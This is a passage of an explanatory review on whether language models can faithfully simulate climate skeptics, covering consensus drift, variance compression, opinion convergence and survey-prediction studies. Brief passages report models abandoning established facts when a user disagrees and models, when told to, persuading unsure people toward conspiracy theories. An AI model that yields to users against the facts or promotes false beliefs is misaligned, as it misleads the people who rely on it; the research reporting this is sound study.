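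Models can argue persuasively for positions outside the consensus, so lack of ability is not the obstacle. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), models told to argue for a conspiracy theory substantially increased belief in it among Americans who had been unsure, although GPT-5.2 almost always refused. Simulating a skeptic is harder to keep up than arguing a case, because an advocate defends a fixed position, while a simulated skeptic has to report what it now believes after each message.

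That question also prompts the model to use what it knows. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) found that models' starting beliefs differed from people's. They also differed between models that reason before answering and models that don't, possibly because reasoning models are better at spotting false statements, which made up two thirds of the statements in the study. A model that has the relevant knowledge has difficulty playing a person who lacks it, whatever the model's values.

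### What a narrower range of answers would do

The simpler explanation, which involves no characters, is variance compression. Post-training may concentrate a model's probability on fewer answers, so that simulated people vary less than real ones. This can look like consensus drift in some cases and has the opposite effect in others.

The invented example below has two simulated people, a committed doubter and one who leans toward accepting the science. The narrowing column shows the result of cubing each answer's probability and rescaling, which makes likely answers more likely. The last column shows the result if a quarter of all answers come from an Assistant who never doubts.

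| Simulated person | Chance of doubting, base model | After narrowing alone | With the Assistant leaking in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed doubter | 80% | 98% | 60% |
| Leans toward the science | 40% | 23% | 30% |

Variance compression and consensus drift both make the second person more accepting of climate findings. A researcher who assigns only an age, a job and a region will often create people like this, and could mistake variance compression for consensus drift. For the committed doubter, the two processes work in opposite directions, because variance compression strengthens whatever answer was already most likely. Variance compression therefore cannot explain why ten ChatGPT agents who all began by firmly believing that climate change is a hoax ended up rejecting that belief.

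Narrowing does not have to be neutral, though. Learning from ratings commonly steers a model toward the distribution

σ(y) ∝ p(y) × e^(r(y)/β),

where p is the model's probability for an answer before this training, r is the rating and β sets how closely the model stays to its old behavior. If a model accepts the science 60% of the time, acceptance earns one point more than doubt, and β is 0.5, acceptance rises to 92%. The answers become both less varied and more accepting. If that habit carries over into every role, the results would look very much like an Assistant leaking through.

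### Emulation and estimation

A model whose answers vary too little when it simulates people may still be able to estimate how much they disagree. Suppose 60% of a town supports a new wind farm. A researcher can have the model answer as one resident at a time and count the answers (emulation), or ask it directly what share of residents supports the wind farm (estimation). A post-trained model might correctly estimate 60% but answer yes in each of 100 simulated interviews, because yes is the more likely answer for each resident.

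Grief-Albert and colleagues compared the two tasks in three base models and their post-trained versions. They used 59 economics questions from a Pew survey and simulated the general public and six groups, such as Democrats, Protestants and people with high incomes. For emulation, the models gave interview answers in their own words, and another model sorted these into the survey's four options. They measured error by Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far the simulated answers would have to move along the scale to match the real ones.

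| Model | Emulation, base | Emulation, post-trained | Estimation, base | Estimation, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.457 | 0.703 | 0.492 | 0.422 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.415 | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.603 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.443 | 0.643 | 0.460 | 0.347 |

Base models were better at emulation in every pair. Post-trained models were generally better at estimation, though the 7B pair showed almost no difference. Two of the three post-trained models were worse at emulation than an equal split among the four options, which has an error of 0.582. The post-trained models' answers also shared 8 to 14 times as many word pairs with each other as the base models' answers did, even though the team had raised the sampling temperature to 1.5 to encourage variety.

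Base models shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, while post-trained models roughly doubled them. If two groups really differ by 20 points, a base model would typically show a gap of 14 points and a post-trained model a gap of 40.

Narrowing would produce the doubling. In the invented example, narrowing widens the gap between the two people from 40 points to 75, while leakage shrinks it to 30. An Assistant that added the same opinion to every role would make Democrats and Republicans more alike. The character explanation can still account for the doubling with the extra assumption that the Assistant plays each group as a stereotype, which is how Grief-Albert and colleagues interpret the result.

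Economic questions also differ from climate science because most have no accepted answer that the Assistant would favor. A model could exaggerate party differences on taxes and still pull both parties toward the same view of warming. The survey is from 2019, and opinions have changed since.

### What instruction tuning costs on SimBench

Hu and colleagues found that post-training had a similar drawback across a wider range of questions. A model scores 100 on SimBench if it matches people's answers perfectly and 0 if it predicts an equal split among the options. The best of the 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8.

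They sorted questions by how much people disagreed, using normalized entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log n,

where pᵢ is the share choosing option i, and n is the number of options. H is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if all answers are equally common. For a yes-or-no question, a three-to-one split gives 0.81.

Across 13 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the benefit of instruction tuning fell almost in a straight line as disagreement rose (a correlation of −0.94). Tuning added up to 40 points on the questions with the most agreement, made no difference when disagreement, measured as entropy, was about 0.8, and lowered scores above that. In a further analysis, tuning directly improved scores by 6.46 points, probably because tuned models follow instructions better, but lowered them by 1.74 points by making the models' answers less varied.

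Hu and colleagues call a question a "consensus" question when most respondents agree on the answer, whether or not scientists do. Researchers almost unanimously agree that humans are causing warming, but the shares in Pew's 2026 poll of Americans (48%, 22%, 12% and 17%) give an entropy of 0.90. By this measure, the cause of warming is a high-disagreement question, the kind on which instruction tuning tends to hurt.

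The comparison is imperfect because Hu and colleagues read the base models' answers from the probabilities of the option letters, but asked the tuned models to state percentages. The tuned models were therefore estimating, which suits them better than emulation, and still did worse than the base models where people disagreed most. The loss could be larger in emulation.

Post-training does not have to reduce variety. Centaur, a version of Llama retrained on data from psychology experiments, improved on its base model while keeping more of the variety in its answers. It still scored lower overall than the ordinary instruction-tuned Llama (8.5 against 16.6).

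### No clear trend across the stages of OLMo 3

One result goes against the idea that post-training makes models worse at simulating people. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) compared checkpoints of OLMo 3, saved at several stages of its post-training, with real people who read online comments and reported their opinions before and after. They found no general trend toward better or worse accuracy across the checkpoints.

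Grief-Albert and colleagues found a large difference using models from the same family, so the type of task probably matters. Pohl and colleagues normally told the model what each person had thought before reading the comments. Many people did not change their minds, so a model could do fairly well by staying close to their earlier opinion, and it had less opportunity to replace an unusual opinion with a common one. Average accuracy can also stay the same while answers become less varied.

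Their topics were universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs. An Assistant committed to scientific accuracy has no obvious side to take on the first two, so the result is weak evidence about consensus drift. It does show that post-training does not always harm a simulation, and that the harm can be smaller when the prompt includes the person's real opinion.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

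Grief-Albert and colleagues propose finding the stage of training at which variety disappears, and checking whether different personas depend on the same internal representations. The first proposal could be tested for climate with the OLMo 3 checkpoints and the base model. Each would play both a committed doubter and an alarmist who believes that warming will end human life within ten years. These views conflict with the science in opposite directions. The prompts at every stage should be interview transcripts, which also suit the base model.

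If post-training only narrows the range of answers, the simulated doubter and alarmist should keep their opinions, and each should answer more uniformly. If the Assistant's own views affect their answers, both should move toward the science, with the doubter becoming more worried and the alarmist less so. A habit of giving highly rated answers would cause the same shift, so this test alone would not show that the Assistant character is responsible.

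The second part would steer the final model along the Assistant Axis while it plays the same two people. If the character explanation is right, steering away from the Assistant should restore the doubter's doubt and the alarmist's alarm, and steering toward it should weaken both. Steering by the same amount in a random direction, or raising the temperature until the answers are as varied as the steered ones, should do neither. If raising the temperature worked as well as steering, narrowing would be the better explanation. The steering would have to be mild, because Jeong and colleagues' strongest setting produced simulated students who expressed more doubt and made more mistakes than real students do.

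## Motivated rejection in people and in simulated people

A simulated skeptic who never changes their mind could be as unrealistic as one who is persuaded by a few tweets. To decide how stubborn an agent should be, researchers need to know how real skeptics treat evidence. Psychologists have good evidence that climate views follow group loyalties, but they disagree about why, and their explanations imply different responses to the same message.

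### Climate views and group loyalties

In *Meta-analyses of the determinants and outcomes of belief in climate change* (2016), the psychologist Matthew Hornsey and colleagues pooled 25 polls and 171 academic studies from 56 countries. Political orientation, ideology, values and worldview predicted belief in climate change better than education, sex or experience of extreme weather did.

*The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2012) found that Americans who knew more science and were better at math worried very slightly less about climate change. A representative sample of 1,540 adults rated the risk from climate change from 0 (none) to 10 (extreme), took a quiz on basic physics and biology, and solved 14 mathematical word problems. Their risk ratings had a correlation of −0.05 with quiz scores and −0.09 with scores on the word problems. This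 is evidence against the popular explanation that skeptics don't know enough science or can't follow technical arguments, because if ignorance caused doubt, people with higher scores should have worried more.

Worldview mattered far more. Kahan and colleagues compared "hierarchical individualists", who respect social rank and dislike collective interference in people's decisions, with "egalitarian communitarians", who want less ranking and more collective attention to people's needs. On average, hierarchical individualists rated the risk of climate change at 3.15, and egalitarian communitarians rated it at 7.4. This gap was wider than party and ideology alone would predict.

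The gap was even wider among people with more scientific skill. Higher scores went with slightly more concern among egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and slightly less among hierarchical individualists (−0.12). Opinions on nuclear power also divided more sharply among people with higher scores.

Kahan and colleagues explain this by the social consequences of holding a belief. One person's opinion has no noticeable effect on the climate, but it can affect that person's friendships and standing at work. Coworkers may avoid a refinery worker in Oklahoma City who worries aloud about warming, or an English professor in Boston who calls the scientific consensus a hoax. Agreeing with one's group is therefore safer, and people who reason well are better at finding support for the group's position and explaining away evidence against it. The researchers called this account provisional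 and asked for experiments to test it.

The numbers only partly support this claim. The difference between worldviews is large, but a correlation of −0.12 means that quiz scores explain about 1.4% of the variation in concern among hierarchical individualists. The quiz covered general science, not climate. A person can also accept that humans are warming the planet but rate the danger as low.

### Skeptics who want to be right

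The political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath raised a more basic objection in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* (2019). They argued that much of the evidence is equally consistent with people wanting accurate beliefs but disagreeing about which sources are credible. On this view, a skeptic who is good at math may doubt more because they have read more from the sources they trust.

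A single response to a single article often can't distinguish the two accounts. Imagine two farmers who both think there is a 30% chance that humans are the main cause of warming. Both read a newspaper report of new evidence that humans are responsible. The first farmer wants to be right but distrusts the paper, and believes it would print this story 90% of the time if the claim were true and 80% of the time if it were false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, multiplies the farmer's odds by the ratio of those figures:

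new odds = (30/70) × (90/80) = 0.48, or a probability of 33%.

The second farmer wants to keep believing what the neighbors believe, looks for flaws in the article, finds some, and also ends at 33%.

Now suppose the same evidence comes from a crop scientist whose advice both farmers have relied on for years. They believe she would report it 90% of the time if it were true but only 30% of the time if it were false. For the first farmer,

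new odds = (30/70) × (90/30) = 1.29, or a probability of 56%.

The second farmer still dislikes the conclusion and goes looking for flaws again.

| Farmer | After the newspaper report | After the crop scientist's report |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to be right, distrusts the paper | 33% | 56% |
| Wants to agree with the neighbors | 33% | 33% |

Real experiments are less clear-cut. If the crop scientist is a respected member of the community, her report may also signal that it's now acceptable to believe in human-caused warming, and the second farmer might change their mind. The best source for such a test is one that the reader trusts on facts but whose views don't influence the group. Distrust can also be motivated, since people may come to distrust a newspaper because it keeps reporting things they don't want to hear.

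In a trial described in Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT change your mind?*, researchers had people talk to GPT-4o about a false or unsupported belief and told them they were talking to a human expert, ChatGPT or a layperson. The label made no difference. Participants became less certain of every belief typical of Democrats and of most beliefs typical of Republicans, but not of the Republican-aligned beliefs about the causes of climate change and the safety of COVID-19 vaccines. This fits motivated rejection, but it also fits distrust, because none of the three labels named a source that Republicans particularly trust.

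Better evidence for motivated reasoning comes from experiments that change people's motives directly. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) summarizes four of these, with 8,558 participants in total. In one experiment, on a 2007 energy law, people who expected to have to justify their party affiliation agreed with their party more than a control group did, while people who expected to have to justify their opinion answered much like the control group. In another, on oil drilling and a bill on young immigrants, participants moved toward their party's position and rated its arguments as stronger only when the text described the parties as polarized. Druckman worked on this second experiment, and his objection allows that motivated reasoning sometimes happens. Motivated reasoning seems to depend on the situation, and the existing climate data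 rarely show how much of the doubt it explains.

### What a faithful simulation would have to reproduce

Someone building a simulation doesn't have to decide which account is right. Both describe behavior that a researcher can measure in people and in agents:

1. **Realistic starting opinions.** Before any discussion, agents' answers should be spread out like real people's, with the right share at each extreme and the right differences between groups.
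2. **Holding on to opinions.** After reading a message, as many agents as people should give the same answer as before.
3. **Uneven treatment of evidence.** A skeptic should find more fault with a study that supports human causation than with one that uses identical methods and reaches the opposite result. Giving the persona a science degree should not remove this difference.
4. **Distrust of sources.** The same text should have a different effect when the researcher attributes it to a different source.

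The fourth property distinguishes the two accounts, so a simulation that reproduces only the first three may still lead to wrong advice about who should deliver a message. Many simulations can't reproduce the fourth. In the 2023 ChatGPT experiment, for instance, the agents read every tweet as a post by a stranger.

If real people follow their party mainly when politics is heated, a simulated skeptic should be more partisan in an angry exchange about elites than in a conversation about crop yields.

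### How far real skeptics move

Real skeptics sometimes change their minds, so a simulated skeptic who never does is also unrealistic. In *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues*, Czarnek and colleagues asked people to describe their main reservation about climate change and recruited 1,947 who had one. Some talked to a language model that tried to address their reservation. A second group discussed an unrelated topic, and a third discussed an unrelated topic and then read a standard statement about the scientific consensus.

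People who discussed their reservation with the model became less convinced of it. The consensus statement had no significant effect on these reservations, though it made general attitudes somewhat more favorable to climate action. Republicans' reservations weakened substantially, but less than Democrats' and Independents'. About 35 to 40% of the effect remained a month later.

Many of these people did not reject climate science. Only 15% expressed the most common reservation, that climate change has natural causes. Another 10% felt overwhelmed, and 8% worried about the economic effects of climate policies. A person who feels overwhelmed may welcome facts that a committed doubter would dispute.

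A University of Queensland trial of ChatGPT, led by Hornsey, focused on climate skeptics and found less change in their views. Scimex's *Can ChatGPT turn a climate change sceptic around?* describes the effects as small, inconsistent and prone to fade. Remshard, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2026) report in *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* that the effects had disappeared after two weeks. The comparison group read a press release about a climate science report, which is a tougher comparison than a chat about another topic and may partly explain the smaller effect.

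Reading about climate change also has a modest effect on skeptics. *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information* reports an experiment in which 935 skeptics each read a newspaper article, either one of 60 about climate change or one of two controls. The climate articles improved overall attitudes by 0.072 standard deviations, mostly by strengthening the belief that climate change is urgent, which rose by 0.230 standard deviations.

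Ratings on Kahan and colleagues' 10-point risk question had a standard deviation of 3.4, so a shift of 0.23 standard deviations would be about 0.8 points, or 8% of the scale. The unanimous group of ChatGPT agents moved 3.3 of a possible 4 points, or 83% of their scale. The agents read about ten tweets each and the skeptics read only one article, and the two scales measure different beliefs, but these differences are unlikely to explain a tenfold gap.

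People also change unevenly, which an average doesn't show. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4o. When the model argued against the theory, belief fell by an average of 12.1 points out of 100. But 16% of participants moved by 40 points or more, contributing at least 6.4 points (0.16 × 40) of that average. A simulation in which every agent moved by 12 points would match the average but misrepresent nearly everyone.

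When the model argued *for* the theory, belief rose by 13.6 points. People can move away from the truth as well as toward it, and a simulation whose agents only move toward accepted facts would miss this. The evidence for this is weaker on climate. In *Gender and ideological orientation moderate the influence of climate misinformation*, people who read a denialist message were more skeptical afterwards than people who read about a volcano (2.96 against 2.66). The difference was barely statistically significant, and the denialist group did not differ significantly from a group that read about the scientific consensus.

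Real skeptics can also decline to read about climate science at all. *Using generative AI to increase sceptics' engagement with climate science* (Bago, Muller and Bonnefon, 2025) used a model to reword the headlines of climate articles so that skeptics would be more willing to engage with them. Those who did engage moved toward the scientific consensus. Most simulations show the agent every message, which removes one of the easiest ways for a person to keep an opinion.

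Participants in the dialogue trials may have changed their answers partly out of politeness. Remshard and colleagues point out that asking the same question before and after a scripted conversation can reveal what the researchers hope to find, and participants may then give that answer. If so, the true change in belief is smaller than the measured one. Simple politeness is a less likely explanation for the results of an earlier trial with GPT-3, in which climate skeptics were disappointed with the conversation but still came away more supportive of the consensus (Barncard, 2024, *Chats with AI shift attitudes on climate change, Black Lives Matter*, University of Wisconsin).

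### People and agents matched one to one

Pohl and colleagues tested the first three properties more directly than the climate studies did, though on other subjects. They asked 391 people in the UK about universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs. For each topic, participants gave an opinion on a five-point scale, read three comments from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their view, gave their opinion again and ranked the comments by how convincing they were. The researchers then built one agent for each participant, gave it that person's age, education, personality scores, familiarity with the topic and starting opinion, and had it read the same three comments.

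Of the six models, only Llama-3.3-70B showed a significant lean in either direction on average. This is a good result, but positive and negative errors cancel out in an average, and results for individual topics showed differences that disappeared in the total. The typical error for one person ranged from 0.64 points for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.90 for Llama, on a scale only four points long.

People kept their starting opinion more often than the agents did, but moved further when they changed it. The agents made many small adjustments, usually of one point. All six models therefore lacked both the second property (holding on to opinions) and the large conversions that were important in the conspiracy trial.

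Most of the models also chose the neutral answer too often and the extreme answers too rarely. In the first few rounds of a climate simulation, this could easily be mistaken for the start of drift toward the scientific consensus.

The models' failure to reproduce differences between individuals is clearest in their rankings of comments. For every model, the correlation with the matched person's ranking was close to zero (between −0.04 and 0.02). Part of this was probably unavoidable, because people disagreed so much, often ranking last a comment that someone else ranked first, that even another person's ranking might have been a poor guide. But each model tended to rank the same comments highly whichever person it was simulating.

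Under motivated reasoning, how convincing an argument seems depends on who is reading it, but in these models it depended mostly on the argument itself. A simulated skeptic with this fault would judge a paragraph about ice cores much as a simulated climate activist would, and the persona's doubt would show only in the final answer.

*Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) points to a related mismatch between people and simulated people on climate itself. In its simulation, one agent tried to persuade a skeptical one. Appeals to trust and offers of support worked best, succeeding in more than half of attempts with moderately stubborn skeptics, while factual knowledge did less well with the most stubborn ones. People gave factual knowledge more weight than the agents did, though the agents' responses sound realistic. A campaign designer who relied on the agents might therefore put too little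 effort into the facts. The experiment used one model and short exchanges, so the results may not apply to other models or longer conversations.

The wording of a statement influenced some models more than it influenced people. When Gemini agents read that everyone should receive a basic income, their support for the idea fell by 0.54 points, but it fell by only 0.05 when they read the opposite statement. People's support fell by similar amounts in both cases (0.43 and 0.36). The direction of the Gemini effect is similar to that seen in the 2023 ChatGPT agents, which leaned toward disagreeing with whatever theory they were discussing.

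#### When the model supplies the starting opinion

Pohl and colleagues also withheld the participants' starting opinions and had the models predict them from the rest of the profile. All six models predicted a distribution that differed from the real one, again with too few people at the extremes. When the models then updated these predicted opinions, their final answers also differed systematically from people's.

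Detailed profiles didn't help much. For three models, the researchers removed the demographic details, the personality scores or both from the profiles, but kept the starting opinion. This didn't consistently raise or lower accuracy. Few of these details predicted how the real participants changed their minds, so they gave the models little useful information. Such details might be more predictive for climate change, where worldview and party matter much more than they do for penalty shootouts.

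*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, by Adiba Proma and colleagues, reports the same problem with starting opinions on more political topics. The team gave 12 models the demographics and personality scores of 341 people and asked the models to rate statements about immigration or about oil and fuel as those people would. The best model's ratings correlated at only 0.31 with those of the people it was playing. People's average agreement was 2.25 on a scale from 0 to 4, while every model that reasons before answering had a lower average, between 0.86 and 1.88. The lower agreement may again reflect these models' ability to spot false statements.

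A climate simulation that specifies only a skeptic's age, job and region is therefore likely to start with the wrong opinions. Supplying real opinions fixes the first round, but not necessarily the later ones, because each of those starts from opinions a model produced in the round before. Pohl and colleagues call the resulting build-up of errors "simulation drift". The drift doesn't have to be toward the scientific consensus, and on their topics it would probably be toward the neutral answer.

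### Convergence where no truth is settled

In *DEBATE*, Chuang and colleagues compared simulated people with groups of four Americans over a whole discussion. They took the statements for discussion from large opinion surveys and an earlier study, choosing ones on which Americans disagree. Many, such as "Euthanasia can be justified", have no scientific answer.

Each agent received a real participant's demographic profile, starting opinion, reasons for it and first post, then had to continue the discussion without further human input. Even with the real starting opinions that Pohl and colleagues found so important, groups run by Llama-3.1-8B lost more than three times as much of their private disagreement as human groups did. The gap was smaller in public posts, where the standard deviation fell by 0.18 for the agents and 0.08 for people. The uncertainty reported for each of these figures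 was larger than the difference between them, so the private ratings are the better evidence.

People with extreme opinions tended to keep them, while agents with extreme opinions moved toward the middle. This seems to be partly because agents respond too strongly to their conversation partners. Real participants also moved toward their partner's position, but less. Later training on the human conversations reduced the problem.

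Proma and colleagues measured the same tendency with different models. They showed each participant, and each agent playing a participant, how a few other people had rated a statement. They then calculated how strongly changes in opinion correlated with the gap between one's own rating and the others' average. The correlation was about 0.32 for people. It was higher for 11 of the 12 models, reaching 0.55 for one small Llama model, and the difference from people was statistically significant for 8 of the 11. The remaining model, a small Qwen model, showed no such relationship.

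When participants could choose whom to follow, people chose others whose ratings were on average 0.95 points from their own. Seven of the nine models tested on this chose others whose ratings were further away. Real skeptics tend to return to like-minded people, whereas simulated skeptics may seek out more disagreement and then shift their views more in response.

#### How convergence can pass for truth-seeking

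Convergence pulls agents toward the group's average opinion whether or not that opinion is true, but it can look like movement toward the truth. Suppose four agents rate the statement that humans are the main cause of warming from −2 to +2. Three are at +1 and one, a skeptic, is at −2, so the average is 0.25. If everyone moves halfway to the average, the skeptic rises to −0.875 and the others fall to 0.625. The average stays the same, but a researcher who tracks only the skeptic sees a gain of more than a point and may conclude that the evidence persuaded the skeptic.

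Groups that match the public will often look like this, because in most surveys people who accept human causation outnumber those who reject it. A simple check is to run the mirror image, with three agents at −1 and one at +2. Under pure convergence, the lone believer falls by exactly as much as the lone skeptic rose, 1.125 points. If the skeptic rises by s and the believer falls by b, then

pull toward the science = (s − b)/2.

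If the skeptic rose by 1.5 points and the believer fell by 0.7, the pull toward the science would account for 0.4 points of the skeptic's rise and convergence for the other 1.1. This estimate is as rough as the earlier one for two wordings.

Convergence could therefore explain much of the movement in the climate debates run by Siahkamari and colleagues and by Taubenfeld and colleagues, because most of the agents faced someone with a different view. It can't explain the movement in groups that started out unanimous.

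Models also yield to users who are wrong. Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026) covers a report by UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and science, and University College London, which tested up to 33 leading models in 13 languages. The best models answered most questions about climate science correctly but often abandoned established facts as soon as a user disagreed. Cheon's three small models, by contrast, never asserted the consensus less often when a user expressed doubt in a single message. The UNESCO tests didn't involve personas, but a model that drops an established fact when a user disagrees might drop a doubt that a researcher assigned to it a few paragraphs earlier at least as readily.

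### Motivated reasoning in models with a political persona

*Persona-assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-like Motivated Reasoning* (2025) seems to contradict all this. Saloni Dash and colleagues gave eight models personas that differed in political and demographic traits such as party and gender. The models judged whether news headlines were true and interpreted figures about gun control. Personas made the models up to 9% worse at telling true headlines from false ones. Models with a political persona were up to 90% more likely to interpret the figures correctly when the right answer suited that persona's side.

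The numerical task comes from research on people and is easy to get wrong when read hastily. In an invented example, crime falls in 150 of 200 cities that ban concealed handguns and in 45 of 50 cities that do not. Crime fell in far more cities with a ban, but in a larger share of cities without one (90% against 75%). Readers have a reason to calculate these percentages, and so may find the mistake, only if they dislike the first impression that bans reduce crime.

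Two differences between the experiments may explain why models with political personas slant evidence toward their own side while simulated climate skeptics give up their side's position. First, Dash and colleagues' models made a single judgment, while climate agents have to keep their opinion through several messages from others. An agent could interpret the first article as a committed partisan would and still be too easily swayed by the next person who disagrees. Pohl and colleagues and Chuang and colleagues both found weaknesses in that later step.

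Second, the right answer in the gun control task depended on the figures in the prompt, so the model couldn't recall it from training. The cause of global warming, however, appears many times in training data. A persona may be strong enough to affect how a model interprets unfamiliar numbers but too weak to override a familiar fact. The modest effect on headlines is consistent with this, since a model can judge some headlines using facts from its training data. No one appears to have compared how the same agents respond to familiar and unfamiliar climate evidence.

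Pate and colleagues tested whether models show motivated reasoning without a persona by repeating the four human experiments described earlier on ten models from five companies. They used the same texts and questions and compared the models' pattern of answers across conditions with the human pattern. None of the models matched people closely. GPT-4o mini's answers correlated moderately with the human results on the energy law (0.53) and negatively on oil drilling and immigration (−0.26). Several models declined to give an opinion so often that the researchers excluded them from some comparisons, and they excluded Claude 4.5 Haiku from all four.

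That result is compatible with the one from Dash and colleagues, because a model without a persona hasn't been assigned a group identity, and telling it that the parties are polarized doesn't give it one. But researchers can't count on a heated political setting alone to produce partisan reasoning. When Pate and colleagues added demographic details for some models in one of the experiments, the findings stayed much the same, so a thin persona may not be enough either.

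The slant that Dash and colleagues found may have a simpler cause than motivated reasoning. A model has learned which side Republicans usually take on gun control, and it could give that answer without weighing the figures. One way to tell the two causes apart is to compare personas with different levels of mathematical skill. Kahan and colleagues found that, in people, the gap between worldviews was widest among those with the most scientific and mathematical skill. If a model is only repeating what each party is known to believe, a persona who is good at mathematics should be no more slanted than one who isn't.

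## Predicting climate surveys and the effects of climate messages

A survey is a simpler test of a simulated person than a discussion is. The model answers each question once, no other agent can influence it, and researchers can compare its answer with that of the real person described in the prompt. In these comparisons on climate questions, some simulated groups accept the science more often than the real ones do, and others are too skeptical. But when models predict how people will react to a climate message, they tend to greatly overestimate how much it will persuade them.

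### Profiles without climate opinions

*Can large language models estimate public opinion about global warming?* (Lee, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the 2017 and 2021 editions of the Yale and George Mason survey. When the prompts gave only demographic details such as age, sex and ethnicity, nearly every simulated person said that global warming is happening. The real figure was about 73%, according to the George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication's summary of the study (2024). The personas included no opinion on climate, so the models had to supply one, and they seem to have used their own default. With the same details, however, the models could reproduce presidential votes.

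The team then expanded the profiles to include how important global warming was to the person, how often they discussed it with family and friends, and whether they knew about the scientific consensus. The simulated answers came much closer to the real ones. GPT-4's accuracy now ranged from 53% to 91% across beliefs and attitudes.

Part of this gain is almost automatic, because anyone who calls global warming personally important almost certainly thinks it is happening. A researcher who has such answers has already surveyed people about climate. Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Societies Benchmark*, compared nine models with data from 20 human sources and found that more personal information improved some models' predictions and worsened others'.

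Even with the added attitudes, GPT-4 underestimated the share of Black Americans who believe in global warming, so in this case it erred away from the scientific consensus.

### Six models and 978 Americans

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions*, ran a similar test with newer models. They had six models answer 20 questions as each of 978 people from the December 2024 edition of the same survey. The prompts gave each person's age, race, sex, education, income, ideology, party, region and whether they were religious, but not their climate opinions. The table shows the average answers to four questions. Higher numbers mean closer agreement with the science or, in the last column, more worry.

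| | Warming is happening (1–3) | Humans are the cause (1–6) | Scientists agree (1–4) | Worry (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 2.59 | 5.01 | 3.06 | 2.75 |
| GPT-4o | 2.72 | 5.17 | 3.55 | 2.98 |
| GPT-5 | 2.88 | 4.37 | 3.24 | 3.09 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.00 | 5.99 | 3.95 | 2.85 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.69 | 5.90 | 3.66 | 3.13 |
| Phi-4 14B | 2.87 | 5.18 | 3.88 | 3.31 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.02 | 4.70 | 2.85 | 2.77 |

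Every person Llama 3 simulated answered that warming is happening. But the Americans simulated by GPT-5 and Gemma 3 attributed warming less to human activity than real Americans do, even though those simulated by GPT-5 were more worried about it. Five of the six models overestimated Americans' awareness of the scientific consensus. The published averages include some answers outside the permitted range, such as a 6 on a three-point question, so small differences mean little.

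The models' answers had 27.9% less variance than people's, averaged over the 20 questions. The reduction was largest on the question about scientific agreement (51.2%) and almost zero on whether warming is happening (0.8%). The 0.8% figure is misleading because Kim and colleagues pooled the six models before measuring variance. Llama 3 gave everyone the same answer to that question, but differences between the models' answers made up for the lost variance. A researcher who uses only one model can usually expect a reduction larger than 27.9%.

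### What the regression compares

To find out whom the models misjudged, Kim and colleagues rescaled each person's answer and the model's prediction of it, then subtracted the answer from the prediction. A positive gap means that the model overstated the person's concern about climate. The team then used regression to estimate how the gap varies with each characteristic while holding the others constant. Being very conservative had a coefficient of −0.077, the largest in the main analysis.

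This number compares very conservative people with moderates. Running the same regression separately on people's answers and on the models' answers shows where the number comes from.

| Compared with moderates | Real people | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Very liberal | +0.115 | +0.097 |
| Liberal | +0.091 | +0.061 |
| Conservative | −0.121 | −0.111 |
| Very conservative | −0.177 | −0.254 |

Very conservative Americans are less concerned than moderates by 0.177. The models predicted a gap of 0.254, overstating it by 0.077, or more than 40%. They slightly understated the gap between moderates and every other group.

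Among White respondents, the regression coefficient for very conservative people was −0.065, but the simple average gap for this group was only −0.011. The coefficient therefore doesn't show how wrong the models were about very conservative people in absolute terms. Both figures would make sense if the models overstated White moderates' concern by about 0.05. The models would then be roughly right about very conservative White people, and the exaggerated distance between the two groups would come mostly from portraying moderates as leaning too far toward the science.

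For very conservative Black respondents, the average gap was −0.155, an underestimate. But the sample includes only 105 Black people and 89 very conservative people of any race, so this figure must come from a small number of respondents.

The scale of all these numbers is also uncertain. Kim and colleagues say they divided the answers to each question by that question's range, but their published variances match dividing every answer by 5. If the regression also used answers divided by 5, 0.077 is nearly 0.4 points on the original answer scales, a substantial difference on a question with four options.

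The models' errors also differed for the larger group who call themselves "conservative" rather than "very conservative". Llama 3's coefficient for this group was +0.075, so it overstated their concern relative to the comparison group. GPT-5 erred in the opposite direction, with a coefficient of −0.027. Across all six models the coefficient was only +0.010, which could make the models look accurate. A simulated conservative's starting position therefore depends on the model, and a researcher can't correct for it without knowing which way that model errs.

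Testing the models with only one characteristic can give the wrong answer. When Kim and colleagues told the models only a person's sex, the coefficient for women was +0.135, but with the full profile it was −0.021. With full profiles, the models rated women as more concerned than men in every racial group compared. This matches the survey for White and Hispanic Americans, but among Black Americans, men were slightly more concerned. The team did not register its analysis in advance or correct for its many comparisons, so these smaller patterns need confirmation.

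### Too similar overall, too far apart at one end

The models' answers varied too little overall, yet exaggerated the distance between moderates and very conservative people. Both can happen because people with the same profile disagree with each other, and models mostly leave that disagreement out. The invented example below has equal numbers of moderate and very conservative people, with climate concern rated from 0 to 100.

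| | Moderates | Very conservative | Gap between averages | Overall variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | Half at 80, half at 40 | Half at 60, half at 20 | 20 | 500 |
| Simulated people | Half at 75, half at 55 | Half at 45, half at 25 | 30 | 325 |

The simulated groups are further apart than the real ones, but the overall variance is 35% lower because the people within each group are much more alike. In the real data, a quarter of the population are very conservative people who score 60 on concern, higher than many moderates, and the simulation has no one like them.

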